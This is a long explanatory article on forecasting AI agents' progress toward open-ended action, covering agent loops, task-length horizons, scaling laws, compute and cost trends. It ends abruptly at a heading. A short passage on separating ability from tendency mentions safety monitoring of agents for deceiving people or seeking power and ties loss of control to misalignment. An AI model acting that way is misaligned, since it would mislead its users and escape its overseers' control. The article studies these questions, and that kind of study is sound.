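# How fast AI agents could advance toward open-ended action in the world, and what the past pace of neural networks implies

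## What counts as open-ended action, and the argument from past progress

An AI agent is a computer program built around an AI model. The model chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, and uses the result to choose the next one. Open-ended action, such as running a business, means pursuing a broad aim over a long time, with incomplete instructions and slow or unclear feedback, and choosing the intermediate steps oneself. In 2026 agents do many kinds of programming well but are much less dependable at open-ended work. People often use past progress to estimate how soon this will change. Neural networks, the technology inside these models, went from labelling photographs to holding competent conversations in roughly ten years, and agents may be on a similar path.

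### Neural networks, training and language models

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which are arranged in layers. Modern networks have billions of parameters, and training is the process that sets them. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how training works. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.) The network makes a prediction from a piece of data, and the training program grades it against a reference answer, then shifts the parameters in the direction that should make the next prediction more accurate. This process repeats with trillions of pieces of data, without anyone writing rules for what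 a cat looks like.

A language model is a neural network trained this way on text to predict what comes next. This first stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any passage, but often in useless or bizarre ways. Developers therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the training program adjusts it toward whatever earned reward. For early chatbots, the reward came from human raters, who picked the more helpful of several answers. From 2024, developers also relied heavily on problems with checkable answers. They let the model write out its reasoning and reinforced the reasoning that led to the correct answer. This works well for mathematics and code. It is much less obvious whether it works for running a shop, where there is no answer key to check decisions against.

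Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of the numbers in debates about AI progress come from benchmarks, so they cover only tasks that somebody can score.

### One agent, step by step

A chatbot replies and waits for the next message, while an agent keeps working and chooses its own steps. *Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes agents, in which the model directs the process as it runs, from "workflows", in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand.

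The mechanism is simple. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a bug in the login code.

1. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt. It holds the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as one that runs commands on the computer.
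2. The model processes the prompt and outputs either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The model processes the longer prompt and outputs its next request. In the example that ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives, the agent reads several files, runs the tests to see what fails, edits the code, runs the tests again, fixes a formatting error and runs them once more.
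5. When the model outputs a message with no tool request in it, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

The agent's working memory here is the prompt, which the harness resends in full on every pass. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a job with hundreds of tool calls may fill it. Bolin explains that Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. What that version leaves out hardly matters for a bug fix, but it can matter a great deal for a job that lasts months.

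### Five features that vary by degree

Even the bug-fixing agent generates a policy, whereas older automation only executed one. Foster (2026) draws this distinction in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* and calls what the agent does "open-ended policy generation". An automated trading system may run for years without supervision, but it follows a strategy that analysts wrote in advance. An agent built on a language model takes a goal in ordinary words and produces a course of action that did not exist before.

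Open-ended action already exists by that standard, so the standard is too coarse for forecasting. Most writers on the subject treat agency as a matter of degree. OpenAI researchers use the word "agenticness" for this. By their definition, a system has more of it if it can reach harder goals in more complicated surroundings, adapt better to the unexpected and manage with less supervision. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) adopts their definition for research use. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, also draws no line between agents and non-agents, and it lists long time horizons and the potential for unexpected change among the things that make a system more agentic. Five features of an assignment matter most for forecasting the timing.

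Of these, researchers measure length best. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled human two hours, not to how long the software can keep running. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is one whose later parts depend on what happened in the earlier parts.

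Goals also differ in how fully they are specified. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rank agents by the complexity of the goals they can handle. The highest rank is for agents that can interpret underspecified objectives and generate their own goal structures without limit. Their examples of goals range from switching off a light to choosing the right interest rate for a national economy.

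The delay before an agent finds out how it is doing also matters. Anthropic recommends that agents get "ground truth" from their surroundings at every step, and lists automated tests among the reasons that agents suit programming. Slow feedback leaves an agent to build on its mistakes and makes practice expensive for the developers who train it.

The fourth feature is the reliability that the job requires. If an assignment has *n* steps, and each goes right with probability *p* independently of the others, the agent completes the assignment with probability *p*ⁿ. 80,000 Hours uses the example of booking a hotel, which takes tens of steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes twenty steps about 12% of the time, while at 99% per step it completes them about 82% of the time. Over a thousand steps, an agent with 99% reliability per step will almost certainly fail. The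 formula underestimates real agents, which can notice an error and go back, but noticing an error requires feedback, so the fourth feature depends partly on the third.

Finally, open-ended action depends on how much of the world the agent can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a financial adviser program that recommends trades with one that executes them. They rate agents by their power within an environment and by the kind of environment. Unlike the physical world, a simulation can usually be restarted.

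Two assignments near opposite ends of all five scales:

| Feature | Fixing one failing software test | Running a small shop at a profit for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Minutes or hours | A year of decisions that depend on earlier ones |
| Vagueness of the goal | The test must pass | "Make a profit", with the stock, prices and treatment of staff left open |
| Delay of feedback | Seconds, and automatic | Days to months, with luck mixed in |
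| Reliability required | Low: failed attempts cost little | High: one bad lease or order can wipe out months of good ones |
| Effect on the world | A few files, easy to restore | Money, suppliers, customers and employees |

People have tried what the right-hand column describes. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners of Andon Market gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna's duties include hiring, stock, pricing and dealing with vendors, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The length of the task alone caused trouble. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that before Luna dismissed a worker for lateness, someone had to remind it of a staff policy it had written. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes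 a benchmark in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, with supplier negotiations, daily fees and disruptions. The simulation keeps the length and much of the messiness of running a real business, but the agent's actions don't affect the world.

A task can have some of the five features without the others. Proving a hard theorem, for example, is a very long task but a perfectly precise one. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI did the equivalent of about a thousand years of thinking to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems that carry a million-dollar award. Approving a large payment takes only a minute but may be impossible to undo. Rapid progress on long, precise, checkable tasks is therefore good evidence about length but weaker evidence about the other four features.

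### Able, allowed, unasked

Forecasts about agents often mix together three questions: when systems will be able to act in an open-ended way, when people will let them, and whether they would do it unasked. A prediction that "AI agents will be running companies by 2030" could be about any of these, and the answers could be years apart.

Ability is what a system can do when put to work with suitable tools. Permission is a decision by the principal, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's term for the person or organisation the agent acts for. They borrow their levels of autonomy from self-driving cars, ranging from none to an agent that does everything without oversight, and they argue that the top level is undesirable unless the system's capabilities and effects are tightly contained. Permission may lag behind ability because of laws, habits or a preference for dealing with people, but it can also run ahead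 of it. Andon Labs, the company behind the San Francisco shop, put an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office and had moved on to AI-run stores and cafes within about a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). This was an experiment, so nobody involved had to believe the agents were good shopkeepers yet. Anthropic said it had a model run a small business because the economic usefulness of models depends on their working for days or weeks without human help, and someone has to find out whether they can.

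Whether a system will act unasked is a question about its tendencies, which are distinct from its abilities. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) monitors the two separately, using "capabilities" for how well an agent does its job and "misbehavior" for unintended acts such as deceiving people or seeking power. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in a passage that ASIS International quotes, ties loss of control to misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. An agent that could run a shop for a year might have no tendency to open one on its own initiative. Ability still limits what a system can do unasked, because a system that loses track of a long project people want finished will probably also lose track of one that nobody wanted. The argument from past progress directly concerns only ability.

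### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Neural networks went from toys to capable chatbots in about a decade.
2. The causes of that progress also apply to agency.
3. Those causes will keep operating for at least several more years.
4. So agents that are clumsy at open-ended work now could be capable of it within a few years.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, and "toys" is hardly an exaggeration. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) admits to having been "very much in the camp" that saw language models as fun toys with no practical use, and to staying there through several generations of better models. Whether the progress took a decade depends on where one starts counting. Brooks, who is more sceptical of fast timelines, points out that the first computational models of neurons date from 1943 and that networks took over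 image labelling only in 2012. Someone who thinks agents are today where image labelling was in 2012 will expect a much shorter wait than someone who thinks they are where models of neurons were in 1960. The premise can be checked against the historical record from 2012 to 2026, including how evenly the progress came.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 2. The main causes of past progress, more computing power and better algorithms, look general, which supports the premise. 80,000 Hours estimates that together they multiplied the effective computation behind new models about twelvefold a year. Irpan (2024) offers a precedent, revisiting a 2020 forecast that giving GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, any intent or agency would be "much, much more difficult than it sounds". But more of the same training, on examples of instructions paired with good responses, was enough to make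 models follow instructions. This also supports the premise, though following an instruction for one reply is far less demanding than following one for a year.

One objection is that open-ended work has no answer key. If reinforcement learning needs quick, checkable results, it may keep improving agents at code and mathematics but do little for vague, slow work, which is also rare in the text that models learn from. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recalls that many in the industry had hoped skill at checkable problems would carry over to messier ones, and that their excitement faded during 2025. By October 2026, 80,000 Hours judged that at least some skill did carry over, with messier work improving quickly from a lower base. The evidence on this premise includes controlled tests of task length, trials on messy work, records from companies that use agents, the history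 of robots and self-driving cars, and theories about whether agency grows with scale as language did.

Premise 3 usually goes unstated. Carlini illustrates the danger with the Moon landings. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew tenfold in its first three years and fourfold in the next four, so an observer in the 1960s could reasonably have expected people to reach Mars, but the funding then fell sharply. The comparison isn't exact, since AI companies, unlike the Apollo programme, have customers. Still, progress that depends on rapidly growing spending can stop when the spending stops growing. 80,000 Hours expects the present drivers to last until at least 2028 and to meet bottlenecks around 2030, unless AI has begun to speed up the research by then. Measurements of how much AI already helps AI researchers therefore matter a good deal for this premise. The evidence on the conclusion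 comes from people's forecasts and how earlier ones turned out.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

The forecast that AI agents could manage open-ended action within a few years is based on an intuition about exponential growth, though it may seem rash to someone watching an agent order far too much stock. In exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large.

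If an AI agent can finish one-hour tasks and that length doubles every four months, it could finish eight-hour tasks after one year, 64-hour tasks after two years and 512-hour tasks after three. If the length instead grew by seven hours every year, it would also reach eight hours after one year, but only 22 hours after three. In general, a task length that starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months reaches *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months.

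Small differences in doubling time change the dates a lot. Getting from one hour to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes eleven doublings, which is a little under four years at four months each and nearly six and a half years at seven months each. Either rate could be realistic, since 80,000 Hours gives the doubling time of METR's measured horizons as about seven months before 2024 and about four months since. But those horizons come from tidy software tasks, so the calculation covers only one of the five features. METR also notes that the early part of a curve that will eventually flatten looks just like an exponential, though it had seen no sign of flattening when it last updated those figures in May 2026.

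## The historical record: neural networks from 2012 to 2026

People who extrapolate from the past decade usually have language models in mind, but agents built from neural networks have a history of about the same length. Oddly, these agents beat the world's best Go players years before they could reliably fill in an order form.

### From labelled photographs to chatbots

In autumn 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an annual contest in labelling photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, had trained it for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, using 1.2 million pictures labelled by people. For 15% of the test pictures, the right label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses, compared with 26% for the runner-up, which used conventional methods. AlexNet could only choose among a thousand labels, but most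 of the field soon switched to neural networks.

Early results in conversation were less impressive. In 2015 Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, at Google, trained a network to predict the next line of a dialogue, using film subtitles and transcripts from a computer help desk. It could talk a user through a problem with a remote connection, and its answer to a question about the purpose of life was "to serve the greater good". But its answer to a question about its job changed from lawyer to doctor when the question was reworded.

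Two years later, another Google team published the transformer, which it built for translation and which nearly all language models have used since. The LSTM, the usual design before it, read a passage one word at a time and had to keep everything it needed from earlier words in a small memory. A transformer lets each word draw directly on the others and processes a whole training passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

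OpenAI then built larger transformers. GPT-2 (2019) could write a few coherent paragraphs before its text stopped making sense. GPT-3 (2020) could often do a new task after being given a few examples in its prompt, without further training. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, combined a descendant of GPT-3 with training on human ratings and a simple chat window. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind the first ChatGPT scored around the bottom tenth.

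Reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, OpenAI's ordinary model of that year solved 12% of the problems and the full o1 solved 74%. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) sorts benchmark results into four kinds of skill and compares models with people. It estimates that models have passed every tier of human expert on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though it attributes this more to breadth of recall than to doing science.

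Training compute in the table below is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies stopped publishing the size of their best models around 2023, so the later figures are estimates from outside the companies.

| System | Year | Parameters | Training compute | Typical ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Label a photograph |
| Transformer (large version) | 2017 | 213 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Translate a sentence |
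| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 10²¹ | Continue a story for a few paragraphs |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Pick up a simple task from examples |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Unpublished | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Pass professional exams |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Unpublished | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Reason through hard mathematics and science |

Between AlexNet and Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, training compute rose about a billionfold in just under thirteen years, or about fivefold a year. The compute figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI.

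### From Atari to coding agents

In December 2013, DeepMind, a London company that Google soon bought, published the best-known early agent of this kind, which played old Atari video games. Its network received the screen's pixels and the score, and estimated how many points would follow each possible joystick move. The program usually made the move with the highest estimate but sometimes made a random one. It then adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual results.

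By 2015 this design, with fewer than two million parameters, had learned 49 games and reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. Slow feedback was already the main difficulty. The design scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before earning any points, because random moves almost never got that far.

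In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, four games to one. It had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee.

In 2019, neural networks reached the level of top human players in video games with hidden information and much longer matches. OpenAI's Dota 2 system beat the reigning world champions that April. It had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years, and it made some 20,000 decisions in a match of about 45 minutes. By October, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8% of active human players. AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human matches, because the game has too many possible actions to learn by exploring from scratch.

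This success in games did not carry over to tasks like booking travel. In 2017 researchers at Stanford and OpenAI built a set of small web tasks, such as clicking a particular button or filling in a flight-booking form, and their agents did much worse than people. Websites don't provide a score for an agent to learn from, and most don't allow a program to make ten million practice bookings. The agent also has to understand requests like "the cheapest flight after six, but not through Chicago." Dota requires thousands of decisions in a row, but its goal is exact, the program can restart the game at will, and losing does no harm.

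Language models gave agents the understanding they had lacked. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, followed links and collected quotations to answer questions. It learned from people who demonstrated the task and from others who rated its answers. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. But its task was narrow, since it only answered a person's question with a paragraph.

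AutoGPT, an open-source program that appeared about two weeks after GPT-4, was much more ambitious. A user typed in a goal, such as researching a market or starting a business, and the program called GPT-4 in a loop to write a list of tasks, browse the web, save notes and choose what to do next. It became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks. In practice it tended to repeat itself, lose track of the goal and run up a bill. That July, four years after the Dota victory, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published WebArena, a set of 812 everyday tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. The best agent built on GPT-4 completed 14% of them, while people completed 78%.

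AI agents then improved much faster at programming than at other office work. SWE-bench, published in October 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems from open-source software projects, and the best model at the time fixed 2%. Two years later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 81% of a subset of 500 problems that people had checked for fairness. Some of that rise comes from the cleaner subset and from better tools around the model. But the basic loop in AutoGPT is very close to the one in today's Codex. The model inside the loop changed most, which supports the idea that general progress in models also makes them better agents. Software also comes with tests, so developers could train models on it in bulk, much as they had on Dota.

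AI models still lag further behind in agentic work than in language. In the *Four-Axis* comparison, models had passed every human tier on scientific knowledge by summer 2026 but were only just reaching the level of a skilled generalist in agentic work. On what the analysis calls fluid intelligence, they were in between, probably above the average person but below experts. If that trend continues in a straight line, it crosses the top human tiers in 2027 and 2028, though four of the ten runs of the statistical model converged on a solution that shifts those dates by anywhere from a few months to years.

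### Why bigger models got better

Developers spent so much on larger models partly because they could predict one thing about them quite well. During training, a language model's error (its loss) measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the word that actually came. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models in 2022 and fitted this formula, an example of a scaling law:

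*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words). *E* is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms are the error added by having too small a model and too little text. The team estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at about 406, *B* at about 411, *α* at 0.34 and *β* at 0.28.

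Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is avoidable. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so ten times the parameters and ten times the text need a hundred times the compute. That lowers the loss to about 1.81 and halves the avoidable part to 0.12. This is a lot of compute for the improvement, but the relationship is dependable enough to plan around.

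The formula has no term for skill, and models gained skills much less smoothly than their loss fell. OpenAI's second-largest GPT-3 model, with 13 billion parameters, got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right. The full model, about thirteen times larger, got about 80% right. This is partly because errors compound over many steps, as they do in booking a hotel. In a 30-step calculation, the chance of a correct answer is 0.1% if each step is 80% accurate, 4% at 90%, and 55% at 98%. Loss is also an average over all text, most of which has nothing to do with arithmetic, so a model can gain a skill like arithmetic with little visible effect on the loss curve.

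On long tasks especially, an agent's steady improvement at each step can look like no progress for years and then like a breakthrough. But the scaling law predicts error on text that people have already written. It doesn't predict whether reducing that error will ever give an agent the judgement to run a shop well for a year.

### Growth in computation, money and methods

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold in total. Developers achieved this by linking more chips, running them longer and buying better ones.

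Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year and the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth in compute. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though this spending also covers serving customers.

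Better methods add to the effect of more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, explains that the two are usually combined as effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. For example, a new method that reaches the same ability with a third of the training compute triples the developer's effective compute.

Nobody has measured that gain well. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. They also concluded that growth in compute had contributed even more than better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic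 progress (v2)* collects two other estimates, of 3-fold and about 4-fold a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a much higher rate when developers reproduce an ability that some model already has, which is easier because they can train on the older model's output.

Ho's own best guess in 2026, which includes the training that follows pretraining, was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Combined with the fivefold growth in compute, these rates give very different totals:

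| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (compute alone) | 5× | 10 million |
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 10× | 10 billion |
| 2.8× (halving every eight months) | 14× | 300 billion |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 50× | 10¹⁷ |
| 50× (high end) | 250× | 10²⁴ |

The central guess thus gives a ten-year factor of about 10¹⁷, but the plausible range covers fourteen orders of magnitude, so the estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily. 80,000 Hours' figure of about twelvefold a year is near the low end.

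Projecting the factor forward would also be a mistake. Ten more years of 3.5-fold annual growth would multiply training costs about 276,000 times. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $276 trillion, more than twice what the world produces in a year. Epoch AI expects present trends to last through 2030, and four more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute about 600 times. But growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold now. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will use a rapidly rising share of the world's AI chips.

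Slower growth in compute might also slow algorithmic progress, because some improvements help more at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the measured gains in efficiency. They took small transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with its older counterpart, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and the combined gain was less than tenfold. They also trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one.

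Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers and Hoffmann's better balance between model size and training text account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more at larger scale. If they are right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from a couple of ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. Multiplying compute by an independent efficiency gain would then overstate how much progress would continue if spending halted. However, the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho takes the result seriously but thinks better training data also matters, since abilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute.

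### Whether progress has sped up

To compare models that are years apart, researchers need a measure that lasts longer than a typical benchmark, which new models may max out within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that the score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

In this formula *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with ability. A computer fits all three to the whole table of results at once. Epoch AI sets the ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences in ability are meaningful. Differences in steepness are another reason that gains in skill are uneven. On a steep benchmark with *a* = 0.5, scores rise from 10% to 90% within nine points of ability, while on a shallow one with *a*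 = 0.1 the same rise takes 44 points.

The index can overrate a model whose developers tuned it to do well on popular benchmarks, and it may give a low overall score to a model that is excellent at one thing. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, discloses that Google DeepMind funded the work and collaborated on it.

Progress was uneven even among the best models. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. Extrapolating from that year would have suggested almost no further progress, but by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 162. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September. Globaia, a website that charts the index, gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, though on a version of the scale where GPT-4 scores 122 rather than 126.2.

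Since the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, the doubling time fell from about ten months to a little over four.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was real. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), and the researchers' own indices of several mathematics benchmarks and of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They tested each curve by fitting it to only the earlier results and checking how well it predicted the next six months,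 then added one more result and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past results well but forecasts badly.

Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Two straight lines fitted the three measures best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress moved to a faster steady rate or is still accelerating. WeirdML showed no such speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best.

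Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can use reinforcement learning at great scale because answers can be checked. Because these measures cover such similar subjects, they are weaker evidence than three unrelated tests would be.

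The timing also doesn't fully fit the explanation. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. The date of a change in trend is imprecise when estimated from so few models, and companies were using more reinforcement learning, letting models produce reasoning text and using more compute on each answer, all at the same time. AI's help with the research may since have contributed too.

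Forecasts of how fast agents will improve depend heavily on the period used. The faster rate since 2024 comes mainly from areas where answers can be graded automatically, so the slower rate from before 2024 is probably the safer starting point for work that can't be graded that way.

### The falling cost of a given score

Once AI systems have an ability, its cost also falls very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about $0.30 a question. Less than eighteen months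 later, a newer one did as well for $0.0004 a question.

Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later they fall by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest the reason is that companies can briefly charge extra for something nobody else offers. Their detailed data cover three years, and they use coarser evidence to extend the trend back to 2021.

This matters for agents because one assignment can involve hundreds of calls to a model. Cheaper calls let an agent check its work or try again, and let developers give it far more practice for the same money. But Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied more than 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and found that the price per completed task had stopped falling. The quality-adjusted price per token roughly halved in a year, but the price per task didn't follow because reasoning models use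 so many more tokens. Answering a benchmark question from 2024 now costs next to nothing, but people who buy the best available work keep spending the savings on longer reasoning.

### Sixty years of research or thirteen

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks most people date the start of neural networks too late, and he begins his own history with the neuron models of 1943. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he points out that today's type of artificial neuron was recognisable by 1960, but that researchers then needed years to develop convolutional networks, which recognise an object anywhere in an image, and backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each parameter. By this count, language models took sixty years to develop, and people declared the technology dead many times in that period.

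Brooks accepts that things have moved fast lately. In his account, a new idea takes ten to twenty years to become solid in the laboratory, and then a gold rush follows in which major improvements arrive every six months or so. It is a mistake to treat the pace of the gold rush as the normal speed of research. If dependable long-term agency needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the right comparison is the ten to twenty years of laboratory work.

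For most of those sixty years, though, researchers had hardly any computing power. Nielsen's *The 80-Year History of AI* describes a neural network that Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built in 1951 from 3,000 vacuum tubes and surplus autopilot parts to steer a simulated rat through a maze. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a rigorous account of what the simple networks of the time could not do, and the field largely turned to other methods. They were right about those networks, but Nielsen argues that the limits stopped mattering once researchers had better algorithms, more data and far more compute.

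Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Over a decade, compute grows 64-fold at the older rate and about a millionfold at the newer one. If progress follows compute, the years before 2010 are a poor guide to the present pace, and the relevant record is much closer to thirteen years than to Brooks's sixty.

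I think the reply is convincing about speed but weaker about ideas. Cheap computing made it much easier to find out which ideas worked, but bigger computers did not automatically produce backpropagation or the transformer. The underlying disagreement is over whether agents lack a concept or only lack scale and practice, and no start date can settle it. Agents also have as long a history as chatbots if we count the way Brooks does. Minsky and Edmonds's maze-runner learned from reward in 1951, and by 1972 researchers at SRI International had a robot, Shakey, that could perceive a few simple rooms, plan a route, push boxes and recover from some of its errors.

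### Written words and recorded actions

A more serious difference between the two histories is the training data. When OpenAI built GPT-3, people had already spent decades putting text online for their own reasons, and OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens of it. The text included questions with answers, arguments with replies, and explanations at every level from primary school up, so chatbot developers had to create little of this material themselves.

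There is no comparable archive of people doing things. The web has plenty of business plans and annual reports, but very few records of everything a shopkeeper looked at before placing an order, the options they rejected, and how the order turned out weeks later. A finished report doesn't show the abandoned drafts. AlphaStar had human matches to imitate and a simulator to practise in, but most office work offers neither. Programming is the main exception, because public projects keep a history of every change, often with the discussion that led to it and the tests it had to pass. This largely explains why agents became good at programming first.

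Developers are now trying to create the missing record. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated workplaces where models practise tasks and are scored, and that Surge AI, which sells training data, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. This could close the gap faster than the web filled up with text, because companies can pay for exactly the practice they want. But adding each new skill this way is slower and more expensive than training on existing text, and someone still has to define success for each task, such as what counts as a good year for a simulated shop.

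## Controlled tests of how long a task agents can finish

People who extrapolate the progress of AI agents usually start from METR's time horizon. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it the best benchmark available for that purpose. The article objects to the suggestion in many posts about the chart that AI models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR measures only how well agents do self-contained technical tasks that a program can score.

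### How METR measures a time horizon

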